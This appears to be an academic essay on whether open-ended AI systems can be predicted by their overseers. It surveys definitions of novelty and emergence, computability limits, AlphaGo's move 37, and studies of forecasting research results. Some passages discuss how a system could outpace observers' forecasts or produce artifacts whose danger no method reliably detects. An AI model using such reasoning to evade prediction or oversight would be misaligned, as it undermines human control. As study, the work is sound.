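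This reply seems to me decisive against unpredictability in principle, but it leaves the pessimist a claim about resources.

 

Whether an observer can forecast an AI system depends on which of them can calculate for longer, and a powerful system might have more computing power than the people who oversee it. Whether it does is a factual question, and people who control the system's computers can limit how long it calculates.

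Hughes and colleagues describe how a system could avoid an observer's forecasts without having access to them. The system contains a *proxy observer*, a model that stands in for the real observer and guides the system towards artifacts that the real observer should find novel and learnable. Some programs already use a language model this way, to choose tasks that people would find interesting. AlphaGo fills a similar role for itself in self-play, where it plays against its own policy and learns from unexpected moves.

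A system can make its proxy's forecast wrong every time and still be easy to predict. Suppose the proxy forecasts whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie, and the system outputs the opposite. The output is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The proxy is always wrong, but anyone watching from outside will soon notice the pattern.

Real systems have more than two options, which makes the outsider's task harder. If a system chooses among 1,000 designs and avoids the ten that its proxy predicts, an outsider who knows the proxy can rule out only those ten. Forecasting the choice also requires knowing the rest of the search procedure, and the outsider may have to run a copy of it. The people whom the proxy represents are in a worse position, because the system can surprise them more reliably when the proxy models them more accurately.

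### A theorem about every observer's theory

Abrahão and Zenil prove a result that looks like what the pessimist needs. They show that some systems eventually escape every observer's formal theory.

They measure information by the length of programs. K(x) is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | y) is the number in the shortest program that prints x when it has y as input. Their observer is a computer with a finite formal theory, a list of axioms that represents everything the observer knows in advance. It observes the system at time t, possibly with small errors, and the observation may disturb the system. The system's history up to a later time t′ is emergent for this observer if:

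K(history up to t′ | everything the observer has) > c

Here c allows for observation errors, the choice of measure and the observer's own processing. In words, the observer would need more than c extra bits to reproduce the history.

If the missing information is finite, a second observer can add it to its theory, and the history is no longer emergent for that observer. Emergence is then relative, just as the walk with the hidden list was unpredictable for Ann but not for Ben. The stronger kind, which Abrahão and Zenil call asymptotically observer-independent emergence, requires every observer to fall short in the end:

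∀ observer, ∀t, ∀c, ∃tₑ, ∀t′ ≥ tₑ : K(history up to t′ | everything the observer has) > c

Because "there exists" comes after "for every observer", each observer can fail at its own time tₑ. There may be no time by which all observers have failed, and a large enough theory can cover any finite stretch of history.

Taken literally, this condition would include even a clock if the observer's calculating time is fixed, because a history also records how much time has passed, and only finitely many numbers have descriptions shorter than a given length. The lemma behind the theorem avoids this problem by giving the forecasting program the time. Roughly, it shows that no program with a finite theory can keep reproducing a history whose complexity grows faster than the logarithm of the time.

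Their main example comes from Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory. The organism in Chaitin's model is a computer program, and each mutation is a randomly generated program that rewrites it. If the mutant is fitter, it replaces the original. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) explains that such organisms evolve considerably faster than they would under ordinary random mutation.

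After t mutations, the complexity of the organism's output is expected to be at least proportional to the cube root of t, while the amount an observer with a finite theory can account for grows only with log t. Ignoring constant factors, a trillion mutations give an expected complexity of at least 10,000 bits, of which the observer can account for about 40. Abrahão and Zenil conclude that the probability of the output exceeding what any such observer can account for approaches 1 as the mutations continue. Their other example is a network of randomly generated programs that exchange information. As the network grows without limit, the average program's behaviour also exceeds what any given observer can account for.

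Both examples therefore get unlimited new information from chance. Chaitin's model also needs a selection rule that no computer could carry out in general, because comparing two programs involves knowing whether they will ever finish. Abrahão and Zenil point out that an observer with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions, could compute both systems. The observer would still need a record of the random choices, because knowing which programs finish doesn't reveal those choices.

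### What remains unpredictable in a computable system

The theorem does not apply to a deterministic program that runs without outside input. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, give a bound for such systems:

K(state at time t) ≤ K(rule) + K(environment) + K(starting state) + K(t) + constant

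Only K(t) changes as the system runs, and it grows no faster than about log t. After a billion steps, it contributes a few dozen bits. An observer whose theory includes the rule, the environment and the starting state can compute the state at any time, so the system never becomes unpredictable to this observer. This agrees with the Solomonoff bound. It also doesn't conflict with Abrahão and Zenil, because in their examples chance keeps adding information that no finite theory could contain.

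By the same reasoning, no observer can predict a record of coin tosses, because t tosses almost always take about t bits to describe. So the theorem, like the novelty condition, does not distinguish invention from luck. It also concerns only the exact reproduction of the whole history after a single observation. An observer who keeps watching, or who wants to predict only some general feature, might succeed forever.

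Computable systems have a different limit, which gives the pessimist a better argument. A fast copy can show what a system will do by a certain date, but not always whether it will *ever* do something. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues construct a system that shows one fixed output until some other program finishes, then switches permanently to an output that matches its environment. Running the copy for a billion steps without seeing the switch doesn't rule out a later one. To know whether the switch will come, an observer has to know whether the other program will finish, and Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for all programs, even given their complete descriptions.

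Their main result uses a stricter definition of open-ended evolution, in which complexity must keep reaching new highs without large drops. They use measures of complexity that count structure and treat random strings as simple, so neither coin tosses nor a program that lists every number would qualify. They prove that if a program could list all the times at which a system is well adapted to its environment, infinitely many of the adapted states would have very little structure, so the adapted states could not meet the definition. If a computable system does meet the definition, a copy of it would still produce every state in the right order, but no program could reliably pick out the adapted ones.

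An observer of an AI system might face a similar difficulty. They could run a copy of the system to see any future artifact, but have no reliable test for which artifacts are dangerous. How serious this would be depends on the system and the danger. Undecidability rules out a method that is right in every case, but a method could still be right in nearly all the cases that arise in practice. Undecidability also doesn't affect questions about a fixed number of steps. Someone can find out whether a deterministic program will produce a certain artifact within its next million steps by running a copy for a million steps.

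## The view that novelty should not be defined as unpredictability

The fourth position is that novelty should not be defined as unpredictability, because a thing can be new without being unexpected. The other three positions all define it as unpredictability to some observer, and differ on which observers matter. If the fourth position is right, a system could keep producing new things that its observers expect, and "predictable open-endedness" sounds contradictory only because of a poor definition.

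### New things that people expect

In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in the periodic table for undiscovered elements and predicted their properties. He expected the element below aluminium, for example, to have a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered this element, gallium, in 1875 and at first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested trying a purer sample, which gave 5.9. Gallium was new to chemistry even though Mendeleev had predicted its existence and density.

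Counting is an even simpler case. Someone who writes down the whole numbers in order knows that the next one will be a number they haven't written before, and knows which number it will be.

Something can also be surprising without being new. Someone who meets their dentist on a mountain path may be surprised, even though they have known the dentist for twenty years.

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, distinguish novelty from surprise by what a brain or program must do to detect each. To detect novelty, it must check its memory for an earlier encounter, whereas to detect surprise, it must compare what happened with what it expected. They complain that researchers often confuse the two, as when two neuroscientists called a naked man's entrance into a classroom "novel" because it was unexpected and out of context.

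The difference between novelty and surprise may matter for explaining behaviour. Barto and colleagues cite experiments in which a light going off encouraged animals to repeat an action about as well as a light coming on. They attribute the effect to surprise, since a light going off presents no new stimulus. But they warn that experiments cannot settle whether novelty or surprise is at work while the brain's mechanisms remain unclear.

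"Surprise" is ambiguous. It can mean a forecasting error, as in the DeepMind definition, but Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi's "Bayesian surprise", which Barto and colleagues describe, measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Suppose an observer thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the next toss lands tails, the observer becomes certain that the coin is fair, and the Bayesian surprise is 1 bit. Every later toss still has a cross-entropy loss of 1 bit, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because the observer's beliefs about the coin no longer change. *Surprise and novelty in the brain*, a review of later research, reports that different studies use both "surprise" and "novelty" for different quantities.

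None of this shows that the DeepMind definition is false. Hughes and colleagues can give "novel" a technical meaning, just as physicists can say that someone holding a heavy suitcase motionless does no work on it. But a result about the technical meaning doesn't automatically apply to the ordinary one. The novelty condition doesn't imply that a system that keeps producing new things, in the ordinary sense, must keep surprising people.

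### Something the observer has not seen before

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, leave prediction out altogether. They consider a process that produces "tokens", which can be goals, policies, observations or anything else. An observer considers the process open-ended if:

∀t, ∃t′ > t : the token produced at t′ is new to the observer

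There must always be another new token to come. A token is new if the observer judges it different enough from all the earlier ones. New tokens may be rare, arriving only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

This definition requires neither forecasting nor learning, although Zhu and Van Roy cite it alongside DeepMind's as if both consisted of novelty and learnability. A process can therefore be open-ended and perfectly predictable. For example, counting upwards is open-ended for anyone who regards each number as new, even though they can predict every later number without error.

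The heated room from earlier gives the opposite result, so neither definition implies the other. The room meets both DeepMind conditions because tiny errors in forecasting its temperature keep growing. But someone who reads the thermometer in whole degrees only ever sees 19, 20 or 21, and sees nothing new once all three have appeared.

Sigaud and colleagues themselves raise the example of an agent whose series of goals is to count to ever higher numbers, and another that must travel at speeds ever closer to its maximum, such as 9, 9.9 and then 9.99 kilometres an hour. They accept that both cases are open-ended for "naive observers". To address this, they suggest either having the observer accept only tokens that are "interestingly new" or requiring the process to keep producing new kinds of goal as well as new goals.

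The first remedy depends mostly on what "interestingly" means. If an observer is interested only in what they did not expect, the remedy is nearly the same as the DeepMind definition. The second remedy still allows trivial variety, as Sigaud and colleagues concede. They also think the main limitation of their definition is that an agent can meet it without getting better at anything.

### Distance from past behaviour

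Novelty search, Lehman and Stanley's algorithm, replaces the observer's judgement with a calculation. It gives a candidate x the score:

novelty(x) = [d(x, x₁) + d(x, x₂) + … + d(x, xₖ)] / k

Here d measures the distance between two behaviours, and x₁ to xₖ are the k behaviours most similar to x among those the program has stored and those of the current candidates. In one experiment, simulated robots drove through a maze, and each robot's behaviour was its final position. A robot that stopped in an unvisited corner got a high score whether or not anyone had predicted that it would stop there.

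The score depends only on how candidates compare with one another, so a candidate can be novel in this sense and still be perfectly predictable. Suppose each robot stops one metre beyond the last one in an endless corridor. If k = 3, the nearest earlier stopping places are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, so every new robot scores 2, and anyone can predict where the thousandth robot will stop.

We could turn the score into a definition by requiring that candidates keep arriving at some minimum distance from all earlier ones, but an enclosed space would eventually run out of room for them. For example, a square room ten metres wide can hold fewer than 140 points that are all at least a metre apart.

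Noise is a more serious problem. If a television has 400 dots, each randomly black or white, two frames typically differ in about 200 dots. Even after a million frames, a new one will typically differ from the most similar earlier frame in about 150. If distance means the number of differing dots, static is much more novel than a film, whose successive frames are nearly the same. The screen has only 2⁴⁰⁰ possible frames, so the novelty must eventually run out, but nobody could watch for long enough to see that happen. Hughes and colleagues avoid this result because their observer learns what to expect from static, whereas someone who uses distance has to choose a better measure of behaviour.

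### Changes that require a new model

*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) classifies a change by what it does to the model that scientists use to describe the system. *Variation* is a change the model already allows, as when a variable goes from 4 to 5 or a finch's beak grows longer. *Innovation* changes the model, for example by adding a species to an ecosystem. *Emergence* changes the language in which scientists write such models, as when single cells first form multicellular organisms and biologists need a new level of description. A system is open-ended if it can continually produce innovation or emergence, which excludes ordinary counting.

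Whether such a system could be predictable depends on how the model relates to what the observer knows. Gallium was an innovation for a chemist who had only a list of known elements, but it was closer to a variation for Mendeleev, whose table already had a space for it. Argon, which chemists discovered in 1894, had no space in the table, and its relatives eventually required a new column. Mendeleev had not predicted it and at first suspected that it was a form of nitrogen. If the model contains everything the observer can foresee, a detailed forecast turns an innovation into a variation, so innovation again requires unpredictability.

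But the model need not contain everything the observer can foresee, and when it leaves something out, a foreseen change can still count as novel under the definition. *Open-Endedness: Definitions and Shortcuts* (Stepney and Beslon, 2016), a short account of the same definition, uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, whose rules refer only to living and dead cells. Someone who studies a running game will want to add "gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid, to the description. Gliders are emergent by this definition, although anyone who knows them can predict exactly where one will be in a thousand steps if nothing gets in its way. Stepney and Beslon also allow programmers to anticipate a new level of organisation and write code in advance to recognise it.

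A drawback of this view is that whether a system innovates depends on the choice of model. Banzhaf and colleagues count the addition of a dimension as innovation. If the model fixes the number of dimensions, a program that just counts dimensions by printing (1), then (1, 1), then (1, 1, 1), and so on innovates at every step. If the model allows lists of any length, the same program produces only variation.

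Endless emergence also needs unlimited material. If every entity consists of ten entities from the level below, an entity at level 80 contains 10⁸⁰ basic parts, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Banzhaf and colleagues conjecture that, in theory, no finite system of separate parts can be open-ended. They suggest calling a system "effectively open-ended" while it is still large enough for further innovation or emergence.

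Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argued in 2024 that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point, because an open-ended system will eventually outgrow any model of its behaviour and any measure that relies on that model. They recommended studying the mechanisms that produce novelty instead. A measure based on where robots stop in a maze, for example, would miss a robot that learned to signal to the others. The DeepMind definition has the same weakness, because the observer must fix the loss in advance. This is a good reason not to trust a single score forever, but a weaker one for not measuring at all, since a measure can still show whether people foresaw the features it covers.

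### Improvement that keeps requiring information

Zhu and Van Roy define open-endedness by what an agent has to learn in order to do better. They study "bandit" problems, in which an agent chooses an action A at each step and receives a reward. How good each action is depends on unknown facts, θ, which the agent can learn about only from its rewards.

They measure how much an agent needs to know to reach an expected reward of ρ, and call this the *bit-equivalent* of ρ:

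B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward is at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action, which measures how much the action depends on the facts. Suppose one of eight machines always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An agent that picks at random earns 1/8 on average and needs no information, while one that always picks the right machine earns 1 and needs 3 bits, enough to single out one machine in eight. An environment is open-ended if, for some agent, the average bit-equivalent over the first T steps grows at least in proportion to T.

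Zhu and Van Roy prove that no bandit with a finite number of actions is open-ended, since naming one of N actions takes at most log₂ N bits. Infinitely many actions are not enough either, because if their average rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the average bit-equivalent grows no faster than log T, however well the agent plays.

Zhu and Van Roy then construct an environment that does qualify, the "insatiable linear bandit". It is like an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed amount to the reward when it is on. The amounts vary around an average of −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so most switches are harmful and the agent can gain only by finding out which ones help. They prove that an agent can learn at the required rate if it considers only the first m switches at a time and gradually increases m. If m stayed fixed, the agent would never need more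 than m bits of information.

Each extra unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits, no matter how the agent chooses. Suppose the agent turns on a particular switch with probability p, and the switch's average effect in those cases is μ. The expected reward from the switch is then pμ. Raising the average effect from −1 to μ takes at least p(μ + 1)²/2 nats, so each unit of reward takes at least (μ + 1)²/(2μ) nats. This bound is smallest when μ = 1, where it equals 2.

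The agent must start out ignorant of θ, because otherwise every bit-equivalent would be zero. But someone else may know θ, and even an outsider who doesn't can predict a lot. Suppose the agent has learned the exact effects of 10,000 switches and turns on only the ones that help. An outsider who knows only the general distribution can forecast an average reward of 833 and be right to within about 50 95% of the time. The outsider would need roughly 6,300 more bits to say which switches are on. The agent's success in this open-ended environment is therefore predictable, even though its particular choices are not.

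This definition applies only to bandits, in which the agent's actions never change the situation it faces, and only where there is a reward to increase. Evolution has no reward set by a designer, and in POET earlier courses affect later ones, so the definition does not yet cover the standard examples of open-endedness. The proven example is also rather uninventive. Learning about one switch reveals nothing about the others, so the agent in effect memorises an endless list, and no discovery helps it make the next.

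### The older dispute about emergence

Researchers in artificial life had a similar argument about whether surprise belongs in the definition of emergence. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, worried that their colleagues applied the word to anything striking, and proposed a test with three conditions:

1. A designer has built the system from local rules, such as how each simulated bird steers by its neighbours.
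2. An observer who knows those rules describes the system's overall behaviour in a different language, for example by talking about a flock that parts around an obstacle.
3. The link between the rules and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Ronald and colleagues accept that their test makes emergence depend on the observer. They write that simulated flocking was a clear case of emergence in 1987 but may no longer pass, because its wide use in computer graphics has made it familiar. A wall-following robot fails because anyone who knows its two rules, to seek walls and to avoid obstacles, can easily work out what it will do. Whether a system passes depends on how quickly the surprise wears off, a point Ronald and Sipper (2001) repeat.

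Their observer knows the design and struggles to explain the behaviour, while DeepMind's observer sees only the artifacts and tries to forecast them. Behaviour that is hard to explain from the design can still be easy to forecast. One case that passes the test is Langton's ant, a program that moves over a grid of black and white squares, turning left or right according to the colour of each square and changing that colour as it goes. After about 10,000 seemingly random steps, the ant starts to repeat the same 104 steps, building a straight "highway" that observers call emergent. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, reports that nobody had proved from the rules that this must happen. Yet once the highway has begun, anyone can calculate where the ant will be after a billion steps without simulating them.

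Some critics think a description of nature should not depend on what surprises people. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, report the view that an emergent phenomenon would occur whatever anyone knew, and that a surprising phenomenon is not emergent unless it is conceptually new. De Haro (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Emergence for the Physical Sciences*, defines emergence as novelty in what a theory describes, without requiring that anyone fail to deduce it. Physicists can therefore connect a magnet's behaviour to an underlying theory and still call its magnetism emergent. Zwirn also removes the observer but keeps a kind of unpredictability. He explains emergence by "computational irreducibility", a formal version of Bedau's idea that people can work out what some processes will do only by simulating them. Abrahão and Zenil's strongest kind of emergence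 likewise excludes surprise but keeps the difficulty of forecasting.

Vega and Nowzari disagree with this view. They argue that whether a robot swarm shows emergence depends partly on what the observer knows about it, and since emergence is often tied to surprise, they write that "predicting emergence is therefore contradictory". One of their own examples suggests otherwise. Each robot turns one way when it detects another robot and the other way when it doesn't, and under the right conditions the robots end up driving in a circle. Their formal criterion for this kind of emergence is that each robot's movement depends on the others. An engineer who has seen the circle form a hundred times can expect it on the next run, and the swarm will still meet that criterion. Vega and Nowzari also say that engineers want swarms to be both flexible and predictable, which would be impossible if predicting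 emergence were contradictory.

The older dispute does not settle the question about novelty, but it shows what happens when a definition includes surprise. A flock can stop being emergent because people have become used to it, even though the flock itself has not changed. That result is useful for studying observers but unhelpful for studying flocks.

### Whether counting should qualify

Defenders of the DeepMind definition can reasonably reply that if novelty does not require unpredictability, a program that counts upwards forever seems to be open-ended, though nobody would call it creative. Each number it produces is new, but we learn nothing from seeing it because we already know what it will be. Researchers who make surprise part of creativity, such as Boden and Simonton, could make the same argument.

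The reply succeeds against any definition of novelty that requires only things the observer has never seen. The table compares the definitions using the examples of counting, the 400-dot television and the heated room.

| Definition | Counting upwards | Static | Heated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Sigaud and colleagues, with an observer who ignores differences below one unit | Yes | Until the frames run out | No |
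| Minimum distance from past behaviour | Yes | Until the frames run out | No |
| Banzhaf and colleagues, with a model that covers all the possible values | No | No | No |

We can apply Zhu and Van Roy's definition only after we specify a reward. If we rewarded an agent for naming the next number, it would never need any further information, so counting would not qualify as open-ended.

Unpredictability is therefore only one way to exclude counting, and it may not explain what is wrong with counting. A system that publishes an ever longer record of coin tosses is harder to predict than one that counts, and it meets both DeepMind conditions, but it is no more inventive. Both systems lack stepping stones like those in POET, which none of these definitions requires. Learnability comes closest, but it concerns what the observer gains from earlier artifacts, not whether the system builds on them.

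Each way of excluding counting has a drawback. Hughes and colleagues exclude it with a test that anyone can apply once they have an observer and a loss, but their definition also admits the heated room. Sigaud and colleagues have the simplest definition, but they can exclude counting only by relying on an observer's sense of what is interesting. Banzhaf and colleagues' definition is closer to what people usually mean by invention, but two scientists with different models may disagree about the same system. Zhu and Van Roy tie novelty to usefulness and can prove theorems about it, but their definition leaves out nearly every system that researchers have called open-ended.

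The rival definitions matter to the question of predictability mainly because they all allow a system to be both predictable and open-ended. If we adopt one of them, the view of Sheth and colleagues that open-ended systems must be unpredictable is no longer true by definition and needs evidence. But changing the definition does not help anyone predict what a system will do, such as which obstacle course POET will produce next.

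## Evidence on whether stronger observers foresee what surprises weaker ones

The walk with the hidden list shows that one observer can, in principle, predict what another cannot. Only experiments can show how often this happens with real systems. Researchers have compared observers in simulated worlds, in Go and in scientific research, although the studies differed in what made one observer stronger than another.

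### Three cellular automata

*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, which separates structure from apparent randomness for an observer with limited computation, has the clearest results. Its experiments use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of on/off cells that all update at once. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. The researchers trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like 48 steps later.

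| Rule | Next state of each cell | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's state | Nearly everything, very quickly |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | Nothing |
| 54 | Its own state, reversed if either neighbour is on | A little more all the time |

Rule 15 is easy to predict because the reversals cancel in pairs, so after 48 steps the starting pattern has only moved along the row. The models' loss never improved on rule 30, and on rule 54 it fell slowly as they used more computation.

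All three are equally easy to predict for someone who knows the rule and applies it step by step. This takes 3,072 small updates, which a patient person could do on squared paper. Rule 30 looked random to the models even though that person could predict it perfectly.

The same rule is easier to predict over fewer steps. When the task covered only eight steps of rule 30, the model learned to predict the result as well as possible, but it remained worse than it should have been at working backwards from the result to the starting row. In another test, the researchers hid some of the 32 starting cells and trained models to predict the row four steps later. Each hidden cell doubles the number of possible starting rows, so with h cells hidden the best achievable loss is about h bits. More computation improved the models' predictions up to this limit, which is set by the missing information. The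 computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h.

The paper's experiment on emergence suggests that a stronger observer may also learn different things. It compared models that predicted the final row of rule 54 directly with models that worked through the rows in between. With little computation, the direct models did better. As computation increased, they learned more structure, probably by recognising moving patterns like the gliders in the Game of Life and learning what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and the amount of learned structure fell sharply. They had probably learned the rule itself and were applying it repeatedly, which takes a short program but a lot of calculation.

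In this case the stronger observer needed less knowledge than the weaker one. The researchers think this is unusual, because for most natural data no short rule can feasibly be found. The experiments show that predictability depends on the observer, but they use a new random row each time and a fixed distance ahead, so they don't show how either observer's errors would grow over one long run.

### AlphaGo's move 37

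In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in four of five games. On move 37 of the second game, it played a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) quotes David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, as saying that players learn from a young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line. Some spectators thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake.

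According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), a human professional had an estimated chance of about one in ten thousand of playing AlphaGo's move. An observer who expected AlphaGo to play like a professional would therefore have a loss of about 13 bits. The estimate came from AlphaGo but was based on records of human games, so it measures how unusual the move was for people.

AlphaGo's own calculations did not predict move 37 far in advance either. Fan Hui, a former European champion, studied the program's data after the match. In a commentary that *Learning to Play* (2026) reproduces, he reports that AlphaGo had predicted a different move only a few moves earlier, and that it found move 37 only after Lee had played move 36. Even an observer with complete access to the program's search would therefore have had very little notice.

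A later program came much closer to predicting the move. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the open-source Go program KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played exactly the same move. KataGo is almost certainly stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the best network in the original KataGo paper was slightly stronger than the final version of another program, ELF OpenGo, whose weaker prototype had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals.

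Whether KataGo foresaw move 37 depends on the loss used to score the prediction. KataGo's choice counts as an error if the observer has to name the 37th move, but as a success if the observer has to say whether the shoulder hit is coming soon. KataGo was also choosing a good move rather than forecasting AlphaGo's, and those tasks have the same answer only when strong players agree. The analyst picked this position because it was famous, so it cannot show how often a stronger program agrees with a weaker one's surprising moves.

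A stronger Go player does not always foresee a weaker player's moves. In the fourth game, Lee chose a move that AlphaGo, the stronger player, had also given about a one in ten thousand chance of being played, and AlphaGo lost.

Professionals soon tried early moves on the fifth line themselves. Silver also describes how AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned only by playing against itself, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study. People clearly learned something from these programs, but the learnability condition requires that they get better at predicting the programs' next innovations, and nobody measured whether they did.

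### Forecasting discoveries from the people who might make them

An observer may be able to forecast a scientific discovery without understanding it, by knowing who is in a position to make it. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, tested this on materials and medicines. They linked the materials, properties and authors that appeared in the same article. A program then followed these links at random. It might start from ferroelectricity, an electrical property, choose an article that mentions it, move to one of that article's authors, and from there to a material in another of the author's articles. If the program often reached a material from a property, scientists interested in that property were likely to know about the material.

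The program used only articles published before 2001 to pick the 50 most promising of about 100,000 compounds for each of three energy-related properties. Sourati and Evans then checked which picks scientists had reported to have the property by the end of 2018. On average, the program's picks were correct about twice as often as those of an earlier method that used the text of the articles but ignored who wrote them. For existing drugs that might treat other diseases, taking account of the authors raised the share of correct picks by 43 per cent.

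The difference was largest for COVID-19. Within 12 months, 36 to 38 per cent of the drugs the program had picked were in clinical trials, compared with 10 per cent for the method based on words. The program also ranked scientists by how likely they were to make a discovery. On average, 40 per cent of each year's top 50 published a discovery about thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials a year later.

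The stronger observer in this study had different information, and less overall, because it ignored most of the text. It was partly forecasting what would get researchers' attention, since the COVID-19 test counted a drug as a success if researchers put it into a trial, whether or not it worked. The study also compared two programs, so we don't know how well the scientists themselves would have done.

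Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to find what they call "alien" hypotheses, which looked plausible but which no community of scientists was well placed to think of. A setting, β, controls how strongly the program avoids what scientists are likely to consider. As β rose, the predicted discoveries that people eventually made tended to come later, and for preventing COVID-19, nobody made any of those predicted with β above 0.4 during the study. But theoretical estimates of how promising the hypotheses were did not fall much until β reached about 0.4. A program can apparently identify good ideas that people in the field are unlikely to consider, though the estimates come from physical models and databases, and most of these ideas remain untested.

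This kind of forecasting suits a system made of people whose careers are known. For an AI system that proposes its own experiments, the nearest equivalent to those careers would be a record of what the system has read and tried.

### Picking the real result

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) compares the two directly using BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts of recent articles in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each abstract comes in two versions, the original and one in which an expert has changed the result but kept the rest coherent, and the observer has to pick the original. A language model's choice is the version that is less surprising to it, meaning the one it gives a higher probability per word.

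The models averaged 81.4 per cent correct, and the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 per cent. Counting only the people with the most expertise on each item raised the human figure to 66.2 per cent. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences containing the result, so they were using the background and methods too.

The models are unlikely to have simply copied from articles they had already seen. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation, such as text that a model predicts unusually well even though it is hard to compress. They found none in the articles, though they did find them in the Gettysburg Address. The models also did no better on articles from early 2023 than on later ones.

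It is less clear what skill BrainBench measures. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also did very well on it. The patterns these models use therefore don't depend on reading an argument from beginning to end, as a scientist does. The forecasts can still be good, but it is harder to know when the patterns will stop working.

People and models also found different items difficult. The correlation in item difficulty averaged only 0.15 between people and a model, but 0.75 between two models. So the models were stronger on average but not on every item, and combining a model with other models would help less than combining it with a person might.

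Most importantly, BrainBench supplies the answer, and the observer only has to recognise it. Choosing between two versions requires one bit of information, whereas predicting an experiment's result without being given options can require many. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *SciPredict*, using 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Accuracy was generally highest on multiple-choice questions, lower on questions that required a written explanation and lowest on those that required a number.

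Across all the questions, 15 language models scored between 14 and 26 per cent, and human experts about 20 per cent. The best models in the comparison were from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the experts were better than the models at judging which of their own forecasts to trust. They were right only about 5 per cent of the time on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without doing the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models scored around 20 per cent regardless of their stated confidence.

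The observer with the lower average loss can therefore be less useful. Someone deciding whether to skip an expensive experiment would do better to ask the human experts and act only on their confident forecasts. Abbott and colleagues' definition of predictability favours this selective forecasting, because it lets an observer withhold a prediction.

On BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more often right when they were more confident. The results may differ because Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the models' internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it.

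### Predicting the results of AI research

Experiments in AI research are especially relevant because AI systems now propose and run many of them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety rules. The observer had to predict which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

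The language models that Wen and colleagues tested did no better than guessing, even with help from a program that searched earlier papers. They then trained one of the models, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 older pairs of ideas. With the search program, the trained model was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. The gain came from training on this kind of forecast, since the original model had already been trained on much the same literature.

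Wen and colleagues compared the system with people by giving 45 pairs of ideas about language processing to 25 researchers, five for each topic, and taking the majority view. The system was right on 29 pairs (64.4 per cent) and the researchers on 22 (48.9 per cent). This difference is fairly small, so it is limited evidence that the system predicts better. Choosing the best researcher for each topic after seeing the results raises the researchers' score to 27. However, the system faced a stricter test, because it was marked wrong whenever its choice changed with the order of the two ideas.

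The system also scored 63.6 per cent on 35 unpublished ideas that could not have been in any training data, including some from an AI program. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a later study, likewise finds that small models with special training can match or beat much larger general ones.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing several observers of one AI-made sequence. Three language models proposed changes to working programs for eight tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Each model made four changes to each starting program and then two further changes to each result, which gave 288 experiments. Five models had to predict each changed program's score from the previous score, the idea behind the change and the new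 code. Bansal and colleagues ran the experiments themselves, so the exact scores could not have been in any training data, but the tasks come from public competitions and the models may have read about what works there.

| Model | Share of variation explained (R²) | Slope of predicted against actual change | Correct direction | Actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
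| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

The five observers saw the same artifacts and used the same loss, yet the best explained almost four times as much of the variation as the worst. Opus 5.5 beat Kimi K3 on all eight tasks. But the other models' abilities were uneven. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

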